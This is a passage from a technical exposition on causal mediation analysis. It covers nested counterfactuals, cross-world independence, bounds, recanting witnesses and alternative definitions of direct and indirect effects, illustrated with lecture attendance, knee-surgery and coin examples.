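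*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) extends this result to utilities that depend on what would have happened under other decisions. For example, a doctor might consider it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let a patient die when the drug would have saved them. The paper proves that such preferences satisfy the axioms if we define them over the decision together with the outcomes of all available decisions. They can violate the axioms if we consider only the outcomes that actually occur.

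We can apply the theorem to the restricted lecturer by treating attendance as the outcome. With "never online" as the default, the lecturer maximizes the average of

40 + 30X_0 + 20D − 10DX_0.

This utility is counterfactual because it uses X_0 even when the lectures are online. The lecturer's preferences therefore satisfy the axioms on the larger set of outcomes. An ordinary utility would lead to the same choice here. If going online is worth 0 and staying offline is worth −20 + 10X, the averages are 0 and −12, which gives the same gain of 12. By this standard, the restricted lecturer is rational but has a different goal from the ordinary lecturer.

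Koch and colleagues explain that with two decisions, such a replacement exists for every *additive* counterfactual utility, which is a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome. With three or more decisions, it may not exist. Adding an axiom that requires the agent to be indifferent to how the potential outcomes are correlated gives additive utilities. A stronger axiom, which requires indifference to everything that would have happened under other decisions, gives ordinary utility.

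Taylor's rule does not fit this framework. An agent with finitely many options that maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility always has a best option that involves no randomizing. But in the paperclip game, only a random mixture is optimal under the rule. The rule makes each action's value depend on what the agent expects itself to do, so no fixed utility can represent it.

The axioms guarantee consistent preferences, but those preferences can still be bizarre. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider someone who must play with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. The player gets 1 point for choosing the first gun and surviving when the second would have killed them, and half a point for choosing the second and surviving when the first would have killed them. If the two outcomes are independent, choosing the first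 gun gives an average of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 points and choosing the second gives 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the player prefers the first gun even though it is more likely to kill them.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose applying the utility to each gun's probability of survival rather than to survival itself. The second gun has the higher probability, so the player chooses it. Koch and colleagues reply that a utility can be extended from outcomes to probabilities in many ways. Another formula that matches the original utility whenever survival is certain or impossible would again favor the first gun. They also show that the proposed utility violates the axiom about mixing lotteries.

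In their view, the problem is the choice of utility. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release defendants or demand bail, and who wants to prevent new arrests before trial. Bail would prevent an arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%. A judge who considers harm caused by the state twice as bad as harm the state fails to prevent would release them, which is a defensible choice.

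Circular preferences are harder to dismiss. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Someone who wants only to hold the better-paying lottery of a pair prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred lottery pays more with probability 5/9 in each case. Koch and colleagues point out that this breaks no axiom on the larger set of outcomes, because "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" are different things to rank. But a person who faced these choices one at a time and paid a little for each exchange could trade A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with the same lottery and less money. If the person instead compares all three lotteries at once by how many of the others each is expected to beat, every lottery scores one, so there is no reason to trade.

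## What experiments and data can reveal about nested quantities

To measure U_{1,X_0} for a student, we would need both X_0, the student's attendance without online lectures, and the same student's score with them. The lecturer either puts the lectures online or doesn't, so we observe only one of the two for each student, even if the decision is randomized.

Robins and Greenland described an experiment that would work, a crossover trial without carryover effects. As Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, researchers would observe a person under one decision, return everything to its original state and then observe the same person under the other. Trials of short-acting drugs might come close. But taking a course has carryover effects, because a student who takes it again already knows the material.

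We can answer some questions about two decisions from data. Suppose half of the lecturers in a department choose to go online, and we want to know what their students would have scored offline. A trial that keeps all lectures offline gives an average of 64, and the students of lecturers who stay offline by choice average 68. The other half must then have averaged 60 in the trial, since 64 is midway between 60 and 68. Shpitser and Pearl note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012, originally 2007) that this calculation works for any decision with two options. No such calculation gives the share of students who would pass with online lectures and fail without them, because that share depends on both results of the same student.

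Some nested quantities are just as easy to find. As earlier sections showed, U_{X_d} equals the actual utility if no chain of arrows leads from D through X to U, and it equals U_d if the decision affects U only through X. Otherwise, we usually need an assumption about how one student's responses to different decisions are related.

### The mediation formula

By grouping students according to X_0, as in the unnesting theorem, we can write the average nested response as

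E[U_{1,X_0}] = Σ_x E[U_{1,x} | X_0 = x] P(X_0 = x).

A trial without online lectures gives P(X_0 = x). A trial that puts the lectures online and sets attendance to x gives E[U_{1,x}], the average utility over all students. But the formula needs the average over only those students whose attendance would have been x without online lectures.

*Cross-world independence* is the assumption that this restriction makes no difference. Formally, U_{1,x} is independent of X_0 for every x, so that

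E[U_{1,X_0}] = Σ_x E[U_{1,x}] P(X_0 = x).

If a coin toss determines D and no unmeasured factor affects both attendance and scores, we don't even have to set attendance. The averages we observe are then the same as those from the experiment, which gives the *mediation formula*:

E[U_{1,X_0}] = Σ_x E[U | D = 1, X = x] P(X = x | D = 0).

In the lecture example, 80% of students attend when lectures are offline. With online lectures, students who attend score 80 and those who don't score 60. The formula gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, the same value we found earlier from the full model. A similar formula gives a natural indirect effect of 70 × (0.3 − 0.8) + 40 × (0.7 − 0.2) = −15.

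These calculations use attendance rates and average scores, but not the shares of the different kinds of student. The first section described another population with the same attendance rates, in which some students attend only if the lectures are online. U_{1,X_0} averages 76 there too. So we can calculate this nested average without knowing how many students would change their behavior.

Cross-world independence holds in the lecture example because the background factors are independent. Once we set D and X, the score depends only on ε_U, while X_0 depends only on ε_X. Pearl proves that the independence need only hold among people who are alike in measured characteristics that neither D nor X affects.

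In an earlier variant, the students who never attend would score 100 if they did attend with the lectures online. If we ignore who these students are, a trial that sets attendance leads to an estimate of 79.2 instead of 76. But if they are exactly the students who live in another city, we can apply the formula separately to local and non-local students. The local students, 80% of the class, would all attend offline lectures and score 80, while the others would stay away and score 60, so the average is again 76.

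The mediation formula also requires data on every combination it uses. In Armstrong and Gorman's game, no player has faced a mace and kept the original ranking of the weapons, so there is no average to put in the formula, even if cross-world independence holds. An experiment that changed players' rankings separately could provide the missing data.

### Three coins

We can illustrate the consequences of cross-world independence with three fair coins, a, b and c, each of which shows 0 or 1. Let X_0 = a and X_1 = b. Let U = 1 if D = 1 and X = c, and U = 0 otherwise. Coin b is independent of the other two, but we leave open how a and c are related.

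U_{1,X_0} is 1 exactly when a = c, so its average depends on how these coins are related. D = 1 is always the best decision, with an expected utility of 1/2.

| Relation between a and c | Average of U_{1,X_0} | Difference from 1/2 | Instrumental control incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 | 0 | no |
| Always equal | 1 | +1/2 | yes |
| Always opposite | 0 | −1/2 | yes |

Trials that randomize D and X have the same results in all three cases. With D = 0, X is 0 or 1 equally often and U is always 0. With D = 1, U is 1 half of the time, whether we leave X alone or set it to either value. Only the combination of X_0 with U_{1,x} depends on both coins, a and c, and no trial produces that combination. The mediation formula gives 1/2 in every case, so it is right only when a and c are independent.

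This example is extreme because the true value can be anything from the lowest to the highest possible. More generally, Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of a direct or indirect effect depends on whether the people whose intermediate variable reacts strongly to the treatment are also those for whom that variable matters most. Experiments on the treatment and the intermediate variable can't settle this.

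### A gene that affects two different worlds

Andrews and Didelez give a medical example with the same structure. D is knee replacement surgery, X is whether a patient over 50 walks at a normal speed (above 0.8 meters per second), and U is quality of life. They imagine a gene that slows patients by damaging the knee joint but has no effect on an artificial knee. The gene also impairs healing, so carriers have worse scars after surgery, which lower their quality of life.

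The gene affects walking speed only without surgery and surgical scarring only with surgery. It is therefore not a common cause of walking speed and quality of life under either decision, so a researcher looking for such a cause among treated or untreated patients would not find it. But the gene affects both walking speed without surgery and quality of life with surgery, which the natural direct effect combines. Andrews and Didelez call the gene a "cross-world confounder".

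Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, though studies suggest that both walking speed in later life and scarring are partly genetic. The example also requires that scars never slow patients enough to change their category of walking speed. If they did, scarring would be an ordinary common cause of walking speed and quality of life among patients who had surgery.

Andrews and Didelez compared the true effects with those from the mediation formula in 327,680 versions of a model based on this example. When quality of life was a score, the formula's errors were at most 3.3 points in either direction. That is about three times the random variation in the score, but small compared with the 10 points by which surgery itself could raise or lower it in the model. When quality of life was only high or low, the errors were at most four percentage points, but they could still be large relative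 to the true effect. In one case, the true natural direct effect was −5.5 percentage points and the formula gave −1.7.

Under their equations for the numerical score, the mediation formula differs from the true value by the covariance between the gene and X_0, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how much the harm from the gene after surgery depends on walking speed. If scars reduce the quality of life of slow and normal walkers equally, the coefficient is zero and the formula is correct, even though cross-world independence fails.

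### Bounds

Without cross-world independence, we can still calculate a range that must contain the nested average. Suppose we record only whether each student passes the test, and the pass rates match the scores in the lecture example. With online lectures, 80% would pass if everyone attended and 60% if nobody did. Without online lectures, 80% of students attend and 64% pass.

The students who pass in the nested case include those who would attend offline lectures and would pass if they attended with the lectures online. Each of these two groups makes up 80% of the class, so they overlap in at least 60% of it and at most 80%. The nested case also includes students who would stay away from offline lectures and would pass if they stayed away with the lectures online. The groups involved make up 20% and 60% of the class, and their overlap is between 0 and 20%. The nested pass rate therefore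 lies between 60% and 100%. In general,

Σ_x max(0, P(X_0 = x) + P(U_{1,x} = 1) − 1) ≤ P(U_{1,X_0} = 1) ≤ Σ_x min(P(X_0 = x), P(U_{1,x} = 1)).

The mediation formula gives 76%, so the natural direct effect appears to be +12 percentage points. The bounds allow anything from −4 to +36, including both limits, so we don't even know the effect's sign. It is +36 if, with the lectures online, the students who would pass by attending are exactly those who would attend offline lectures, and all the others would pass without attending.

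Robins and Richardson derived these bounds in 2010. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, extended them to intermediate variables with more than two values. They also showed that the bounds meet if either response is the same for everyone. In the original lecture example, for instance, every student with online lectures scores 80 if present and 60 if absent. A trial that set attendance would show that these scores don't vary between students, so we could conclude that the average is 76 without assuming cross-world independence.

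Robins and Richardson called their bounds sharp, meaning that the limits can be reached. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, find that values outside these bounds are impossible, but that the limits may not be reachable. They also derive bounds for two intermediate variables in sequence.

The bounds can be too wide to be useful. In the knee-surgery case with a true effect of −5.5 percentage points, the bounds ran from −42.4 to +56.6. Andrews and Didelez still recommend reporting them, because the bounds show how much of a more precise result comes from the data and how much from the extra assumption.

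### When independent background factors are not enough

In the three-coin example, the problem arises because the background factors of X and U may be related. A nested quantity can also be unknowable when all background factors are independent. Let W be a variable that the decision can affect, let X copy W, and let U = 1 when W = X and 0 otherwise. W depends on a fair coin ε in one of two ways:

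- In the *steady model*, W = ε under both decisions.
- In the *flipping model*, W = ε if D = 0 and W = 1 − ε if D = 1.

The models give the same results in every experiment. Under either decision, W is 0 or 1 equally often. If we leave X alone, it matches W and U is 1. If we fix X, it matches W half the time. If we set both W and X, U depends only on whether the two values are equal.

Suppose D = 1, but we give X the value it would have had under D = 0. In both models, X_0 = ε. In the steady model W = ε, so U_{X_0} = 1, but in the flipping model W = 1 − ε, so U_{X_0} = 0. The utilities are the same if D = 0 and we give X the value X_1. So only the flipping model has an instrumental control incentive on X.

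Every policy has the same expected utility in both models, so an agent that learns only from the results of its decisions would have no reason to behave differently in one than in the other. Whether it has an incentive on X depends on how W would have turned out in the same case under the other decision, which neither the agent nor anyone studying it ever observes.

### The recanting witness

W is a recanting witness in the flipping model because, to calculate U_{X_0}, we need the value of W under D = 0 in the equation for X and its value under D = 1 in the equation for U.

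Pearl showed in 2001 that some path-specific effects are unknowable even when background factors are independent, and left it to readers to determine which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) solved the problem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. As in the earlier procedure for substituting values arrow by arrow, we mark each arrow as active or inactive. A variable R other than D is a recanting witness if

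- a chain of active arrows leads from D to R,
- a chain of active arrows leads from R to U, and
- another chain from R to U contains an inactive arrow.

If the graph contains a recanting witness, even every possible experiment on the model's variables does not determine the path-specific effect, because two models with the same graph can have the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects. If there is no recanting witness and the background factors are independent, experiments do determine the effect.

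Avin and colleagues prove the positive half of the theorem by moving the inactive arrows upstream without changing the effect. For example, if every arrow out of a variable is inactive, we can reactivate those arrows and deactivate the ones into it. If there is no recanting witness, we can continue until all the inactive arrows start at D. Every other variable then needs only one value, and we can find the probabilities separately and multiply them.

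With a recanting witness R, calculating the effect along the chosen paths requires P(R_0 = r and R_1 = r'), the joint probability that R would be r under decision 0 and r' under decision 1. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't determine this effect by constructing two models that agree on every experiment but differ in this joint probability. In an extended version of these models, the probability that the outcome is 1 with only the chosen paths active is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

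In the main example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this question, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers in this model.

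### An algorithm for any combination of data

The recanting-witness theorem covers path-specific effects and assumes that researchers could carry out every experiment. Shpitser and Pearl developed an algorithm for a wider class of questions, again assuming that all experiments are available. Correa and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021. Their algorithm takes a causal graph, a question and a list of the available observational and experimental data. It then works roughly as follows:

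1. Use the unnesting theorem to remove all nesting from the expression.
2. Add the variables that causally precede those in the expression and sum over their values, so that each response appears with its direct causes set.
3. Split the joint probability into factors, keeping variables together only if shared background factors connect them.
4. Check whether any factor requires the same variable to have two different values. If one does, no experiment can supply it.
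5. Calculate the remaining factors from the available data, if possible.

For the lecture example, this gives

P(U_{1,X_0} = u) = Σ_x P(U_{1,x} = u) P(X_0 = x).

D has only one value in each factor, so we can find both factors from experiments. With W in the model, the result is

P(U_{1,X_0} = u) = Σ P(U_{w,x} = u) P(X_{w'} = x) P(W_1 = w and W_0 = w'),

where the sum is over x, w and w'. The last factor requires D to be both 1 and 0, so the algorithm fails. The two possibilities for W in the previous example show why it must.

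Correa and colleagues prove that the algorithm is *complete*, which means that if it finds no formula, the graph and the available data do not determine the answer. A researcher can also use it to decide which experiments are needed. In one of their examples, exercise affects cardiovascular disease directly and through cholesterol. Finding the natural direct effect requires observational data and an experiment on exercise, but no experiment on cholesterol.

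The algorithm assumes the graph is correct. If we apply it to the three-coin model without indicating that a and c may be related, it returns the mediation formula and an answer of 1/2, which is wrong if the coins always match. If we do indicate a shared background factor, it correctly reports that the data don't determine the answer.

### Assumptions that lead to an answer

Researchers can also calculate nested quantities by assuming more about the equations. In the linear model with four paths, W = 3D, so the decision raises W by 3 in every case. W is a recanting witness there too, but we can calculate each path's effect because W_0 determines W_1. Andrews and Didelez describe a more general version of this assumption for continuous variables, called rank preservation, which says that if one person has a higher value than another under one decision, that person also has a higher value under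 the other decision.

We might instead assume that the decision never lowers a two-valued variable such as W. W is equally likely to be 1 under either decision, so the decision could not raise W for anyone without lowering it for someone else. Under this assumption, W_0 and W_1 must therefore be equal, which rules out the flipping model. If we assume instead that W_0 and W_1 are independent, the average of U_{X_0} under D = 1 is 1/2. Miles and colleagues consider independence biologically unlikely, since a person's responses under different treatments are usually related.

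An assumption about the outcome can make the joint probability unnecessary. If recordings are worth the same to a student whether or not the student attends, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect, which a trial can measure. Robins and Greenland showed that this does not require cross-world independence. Petersen and colleagues later weakened the condition, requiring only that the average benefit of recordings at each level of attendance be the same among students who would naturally have that level as among all students.

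All of these assumptions need support from knowledge of the subject. Miles and colleagues quote Robins and Richardson, who "do not advocate blithely adopting such assumptions" just to get an answer. Miles and colleagues studied how much the effect of HIV drugs in Nigeria depended on patients taking them as prescribed, and found that the results were somewhat sensitive to the choice of assumptions.

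### Two classes of causal model

People who disagree about cross-world independence also disagree about what a causal graph means. Suppose a graph has arrows from D to X, from D to U and from X to U, with no unmeasured common causes. In Pearl's models, which statisticians call *cross-world models*, U_{d',x} is independent of X_d for any two decisions d and d'. In the *single-world models* that Robins introduced in 1986, the graph implies this independence only when d and d' are the same.

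*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) stresses that single-world models leave open whether responses to different decisions are dependent. Every cross-world model is therefore also a single-world model, but not vice versa. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) calls the single-world approach "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative". The approach assumes that a student has a definite response to every decision, but assumes little about how these responses are related.

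Pearl's assumption that background factors are independent is much stronger than it looks. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of causal frameworks, counts how many probabilities a modeler can choose freely in an example. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the modeler can choose 121, but if background factors are also independent, only 19. We also get 19 for a model in which D, X and U each have two values: one probability for the decision, three for the four ways X can respond to D, and fifteen for the sixteen ways U can respond to D and X.

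Robins and Richardson describe why researchers such as Dawid, who hold that scientific claims must be open to refutation, object to cross-world models. A cross-world model can give an exact number for a natural direct effect, and no experiment on D, X and U could refute that number. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the number is wrong even though the model correctly predicts every such experiment. The three-coin example with a = c is another such case.

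They also give several replies to this objection. Many experiments that are possible in principle would be unethical or impractical. We can apply the results of others to a different population only if we assume that it resembles the people in the trial. Every experiment also relies on the untestable assumption that the intervention affects other variables only through the variable it sets. The line between testable and untestable claims is therefore less sharp than the objection implies.

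A more direct defense of cross-world models is that responses of different variables can be dependent only if they have a common cause, and that common causes belong in the graph. On this view, a graph of knee surgery that omits the gene is incomplete. Pearl argues that we can judge whether potential responses are independent only by thinking about the equations and what influences them.

The disagreement is then about whether we may conclude that X and U have no common cause if trials find none under either decision. The gene escapes detection only because surgery both stops its effect on walking speed and creates the scars through which the gene affects quality of life. If surgery only reduced the effect on walking speed, the gene would be a common cause among treated patients, and researchers might detect it. Pearl's assumption is therefore more plausible when careful trials find no confounding,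 but it is still a judgment about how nature works, and bounds or a sensitivity analysis should accompany it.

Robins and Richardson try to reconcile the two sides by asking whether one could split the treatment into parts and vary each separately. If so, an experiment could measure an effect equal to the natural one.

### Counterfactual assumptions as choices

Pearl's assumption concerns how the responses of different variables are related. It doesn't determine how one variable's responses to two decisions are related, so the steady and flipping models are both possible. De Lara (2025) argues in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* that where no experiment can test this relation, modelers can only choose it.

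De Lara's example is a trial of a drug with doses from 0 to 10. The average health outcome at dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and individual outcomes follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 1. Alice took a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5, when the average at that dose is about 7.8. We want to know how she would have done on a dose of 6, where the average is about 9.7. Three structural causal models fit the trial equally well:

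- If Alice's distance below the average would have stayed the same, her outcome would have been about 6.9.
- If people who do badly on low doses do well on high ones, it would have been about 12.6.
- If her results at the two doses are only partly related, it would probably have been close to 8.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

De Lara proposes keeping the testable probabilities separate from this choice, so that researchers can change the choice without changing the predictions for experiments. He argues that we still need such choices because concepts like individual harm and fairness depend on them.

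The assumed relation between X_0 and X_1 does not always matter for nested responses. In the basic lecture model, U_{1,X_0} uses a student's attendance under decision 0 (X_0) but not under decision 1 (X_1), so its average is 76 whatever that relation is, as long as background factors are independent. With a recanting witness, the answer can depend entirely on the assumed relation.

### When a simulator is enough

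The difficulty disappears if we know all the equations and the probabilities of the background factors. A program can then follow the five steps from the second section by reusing the same random numbers under both decisions. Correa and colleagues point out that complete knowledge is unrealistic for most real systems. But designers have it when they train an AI system in an environment they programmed.

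A simulator's programmer must get the probabilities right and also decide which random numbers stay the same when the decision changes. Suppose a program takes random numbers from a list and uses one to determine W. If going online makes the program use an extra number first, W will depend on different numbers under the two decisions. W_0 and W_1 will then be independent, and U_{X_0} will average 1/2 under D = 1, rather than 1 as in the steady model or 0 as in the flipping model. The program would still give the correct results for every ordinary experiment. The sepsis researchers did not know the true model behind their simulator, so they had to assume noise monotonicity to relate outcomes under different decisions.

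Nested quantities can be computed exactly for a simulated system if the simulator's code specifies how each case would respond to other decisions. For example, the designers of a recommendation system can calculate what opinions each simulated user would have had under a default policy. To apply the result to real users, they must assume that the simulator correctly links the opinions one person would have under two different policies. They cannot confirm that link with any amount of click data.

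## Definitions of direct and indirect effect that an experiment could carry out

Outside a simulator, researchers can instead define direct and indirect effects so that some experiment would measure them, which avoids untestable assumptions about one person's responses to two decisions. In the lecture example, several such definitions give 76, the same as the nested potential response U_{1,X_0}. The answers differ when students vary in ways the data don't show, or when there is a recanting witness.

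### Splitting the decision

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, noticed that the examples used to motivate natural direct effects often involve no intervention on the intermediate variable. In the smoking trial described earlier, X is high blood pressure and U is a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine-free cigarettes will soon go on sale, separating two components of smoking that have always occurred together. Suppose also that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure. The rate of heart attacks among smokers who switch would then be the average of U_{1,X_0}, and nobody would have to set anyone's blood pressure.

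Putting lectures online also has two components. Let A = 1 if the lecturer announces at the start of term that there will be recordings, and R = 1 if students have recordings when they revise. Until now, both have been equal to D. Attendance responds to the announcement and the score responds to the recordings, so U = 40 + 30X + 20R − 10RX. A trial with four groups of students could vary the two components separately, with these average scores:

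| | No recordings (R = 0) | Recordings (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not announced (A = 0) | 64 | 76 |
| Announced (A = 1) | 49 | 66 |

The group with unannounced recordings corresponds to the secret recording from earlier sections. In the group with an announcement but no recordings, the lecturer promised them but did not provide them. A and R also physically implement the two switches that we used to test for an instrumental control incentive.

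For the 76 to equal the average of U_{1,X_0}, the announcement must affect scores only through attendance, and the recordings must not affect attendance. If both conditions hold for every student, the two quantities are equal for each student. The trial then measures the natural direct effect even if attendance and scores have an unmeasured common cause.

Suppose instead that students who expect recordings take worse notes in class, which lowers their scores by 5 points. The original score equation already includes this loss, so U_{1,X_0} still averages 76. But students who attend without knowing about the recordings would score 85, so the trial would give 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. The lecturer could detect the problem by comparing the two groups with recordings, because students who attend would score 85 in the group that doesn't expect them and 80 in the group that does.

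Robins and colleagues prove that the mediation formula predicts scores in the unannounced-recordings group from the two existing groups if two conditions hold. Without an announcement, attendance must have the same distribution whether or not there are recordings. With recordings, scores at each level of attendance must have the same distribution whether or not there was an announcement. A trial with all four groups can test both conditions.

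Such a trial could also distinguish two cases of the three-coin example that no trial setting only D and X can distinguish. In this example, X_0 is coin a and, under D = 1, U is 1 if X matches coin c. If we can split the decision so that X responds to D = 0 and U responds to D = 1, the average utility is 1 if a and c always match and 1/2 if they are independent.

Robins and colleagues give a more realistic example with the same structure. A drug for river blindness can harm the eyes by provoking an immune reaction. In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign the drug at random and open a clinic that treats the reaction. People outside the trial have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. Those who are keener on medical care take it more often, but their keenness does not otherwise affect their sight. Inside the trial, keener people use the clinic more often, but they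 are no more likely to get the drug.

So a researcher would find no common cause of drug use and sight in either setting. But keenness affects both who takes the drug outside the trial and how well people see when they have a clinic. The mediation formula can therefore give the wrong answer about how a clinic would help people who choose the drug for themselves. Researchers could find the right answer by opening a clinic to these people after they have decided about the drug. Unlike Andrews and Didelez's example, this one doesn't require a gene with unusual properties.

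If there is no recanting witness, every path-specific effect corresponds to a trial in which each arrow out of the decision has its own component. The correspondence fails if there is a recanting witness W. In the trial with unannounced recordings, W takes the value W_0 if only the announcement affects it and W_1 if only the recordings do. If both affect it, it may take neither value. The trial does not produce U_{1,X_0} in any of these cases, because that would require W_0 in the equation for X and W_1 in the equation for U. In the flipping model from the previous section, the only arrow out of D leads to W, so D cannot be split into components for separate arrows.

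The main limitation is that the components must exist so that an experimenter can vary them, and writing down two artificial copies of a decision does not ensure this. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* describes the approach as reasonable for vaccines whose constituents researchers can separate, and more contentious for many other treatments.

Robins and colleagues suggest that nested counterfactuals may be like Wittgenstein's ladder, which one can discard after climbing it. This is reasonable for researchers choosing what to test. But the definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a nested counterfactual, and a lecturer who cannot keep recordings secret still has such an incentive on attendance.

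### Drawing the intermediate variable by lot

*Interventional effects* replace X_d with G_d, a random draw from the distribution of X_d. In the lecture example, the lecturer would put the lectures online and hold a lottery to decide which 80% of students attend. The average of U_{1,G_0} is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76. Researchers can estimate interventional effects without assuming cross-world independence, even if there is a recanting witness. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, traces the idea to 2003 work by Robins and its popularity to a 2014 paper by VanderWeele and colleagues.

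The lottery does not depend on which students would have come, so in the variant where the never-attenders would score 100 if they attended online lectures, it gives the 79.2 calculated earlier instead of 76. A lottery at the 30% attendance rate for online lectures would give 0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 60 = 67.2, although the actual average is 66. The interventional direct effect of going online is 79.2 − 64 = 15.2, and the interventional indirect effect is 67.2 − 79.2 = −12. They add up to 3.2 instead of the total effect of 2. If the never-attenders are exactly the students who live in another city, the lecturer can avoid these errors by holding separate lotteries for local and non-local students.

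Miles's more basic objection is that interventional effects can violate what he calls the *sharp null criterion*, which requires an indirect effect to be zero if the decision does not affect any individual's outcome through X. Suppose that half of the students attend only if the lectures are not online, and that with recordings they score 60 whether they attend or not. The other half never attend, but with recordings they would score 80 if they did and 60 otherwise.

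With the lectures online, everyone scores 60, and restoring each student's old attendance would not change anyone's score. But a lottery at the old attendance rate would send half the class to the lectures, including half of the students who would benefit. The average would rise to 65, so the interventional indirect effect of going online is −5.

Miles shows that such violations can occur when there is a recanting witness or cross-world independence fails. Most of the assumptions he considers for ruling them out would also let researchers calculate the natural indirect effect, so the interventional indirect effect would have no clear advantage.

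The following table compares the definitions for D = 1 and d = 0.

| Example | U_{1,X_0} | Split decision | X drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lecture example | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Never-attenders would score 100 if they came | 76 | 76 | 79.2 |
| Three coins, a and c always equal | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Flipping model | 0 | nothing to split | 1/2 |

In the flipping model, expected utility under the lottery is 1/2 whichever decision's distribution we use for X, so the interventional indirect effect is zero. Yet giving X the value X_0 would reduce utility from 1 to 0 in every case. Interventional effects can therefore be zero when every individual has an effect, and can also be nonzero when no individual has one.

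They are still the right quantities for someone who plans to change the distribution of X and does not care which individuals get which value. But *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* points out that doctors rarely assign anything to patients this way.

### Regimes instead of potential responses

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, avoid potential responses. They compare *regimes*, which are ways for a variable to get its value. A researcher can leave the variable alone, fix it, set it by a rule or draw its value from a distribution. A direct effect is the change in average utility when D changes but the way X gets its value stays the same.

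The direct effect is called the controlled direct effect if X is fixed at one value, and a *standardized direct effect* if X is drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Statisticians do something similar when they compare death rates in two towns as if both had the same mix of ages. In the example from an earlier section, going online would add 14 points if 60% of students attended in either case, which is a standardized direct effect. If 80% attended in either case, as they do when lectures are offline, going online would add 12 points, which is the natural direct effect.

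Didelez and colleagues accept the natural effect only if drawing X from its own distribution under d gives the same result as setting D to d without intervening on X. In the variant where never-attenders would score 100, the lottery gives 67.2 and actual attendance gives 66, so the natural direct effect is undefined unless the researcher uses separate distributions for local and non-local students.

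The natural effect is also undefined if there is a recanting witness, because it is unclear whether W should respond to the old decision or the new one. In that case, the researcher can treat W and X together as the intermediate variable. This approach is more cautious than using interventional effects, since it gives no natural effect when the lottery would give a misleading one.

Didelez and colleagues describe two designs that could measure natural effects. One is a placebo trial, in which all patients receive tablets that look identical, so the psychological effect of being treated is the same for everyone and any difference comes from the active ingredient. The design fails if the ingredient has a noticeable side effect, because patients can then guess which tablet they received.

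In the other design, researchers change real CVs so that every applicant appears to be male, then give them to managers. The remaining difference in hiring is the indirect effect of sex through qualifications. In the earlier hiring example, this effect is −18 percentage points.

Didelez and colleagues think that such designs are rarely possible and that standardized effects are usually more relevant in practice.

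### Organic interventions

Many intermediate variables have no obvious method for setting them. Lok (2015), in *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects*, quotes the example of body mass index. There are many ways to bring someone's index to 25, and each may affect health differently. Lok therefore defines direct and indirect effects using an additional treatment, called an *organic intervention*, that meets two conditions:

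- With the new decision and the additional treatment, X has the same distribution as under the old decision.
- Among people with the same value of X under the new decision, the outcome has the same distribution with and without the additional treatment.

Both conditions apply within groups that have the same values of the common causes of X and U. For a drug that lowers blood pressure, the additional treatment might be a dose of salt that raises it again. The first condition requires the right dose, and the second requires that salt affect heart attacks only through blood pressure.

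The lecturer could put the lectures online and offer a free breakfast that brings attendance back to 80%. If students who attend still average 80 and the others still average 60, the overall average is 76. The breakfast doesn't have to attract the same students who would have come to offline lectures.

In the variant where never-attenders would score 100 if they came, suppose the breakfast attracts all of them and some of the students who stopped coming when the lectures went online. Attendance would then be 80%, with attending students averaging 85 and the whole class averaging 80. A trial comparing offline lectures, online lectures, and online lectures with breakfast would show that the breakfast is not organic, because the average for attending students would rise from 80 to 85.

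Organic direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, here 12 − 10 = 2. Lok proves that they equal the natural effects under the usual cross-world assumption. Without this assumption, organic and natural effects can differ. In the three-coin example, X has the same distribution under both decisions, so doing nothing counts as an organic intervention and the organic indirect effect is zero. But if coins a and c always match, giving X the value X_0 would raise average utility from 1/2 to 1.

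*Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (Lok and Bosch, 2020) also defines effects relative to no treatment, using an additional intervention that changes X as the treatment would. This can help researchers select drugs for trials, because they need outcome data only from untreated people. Lok and Bosch used data on 124 people with HIV who had interrupted their standard treatment and had received no new therapy intended to cure the disease. From these data and an assumed effect of a new therapy on the amount of virus remaining in the body, they estimated how the therapy would affect control of the virus after standard treatment stopped.

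Similarly, a lecturer who has never put lectures online could estimate the indirect effect of doing so from offline scores and an expected fall in attendance from 80% to 30%. The estimate is (0.3 − 0.8) × (70 − 40) = −15, which equals the natural indirect effect.

### Recanting twins

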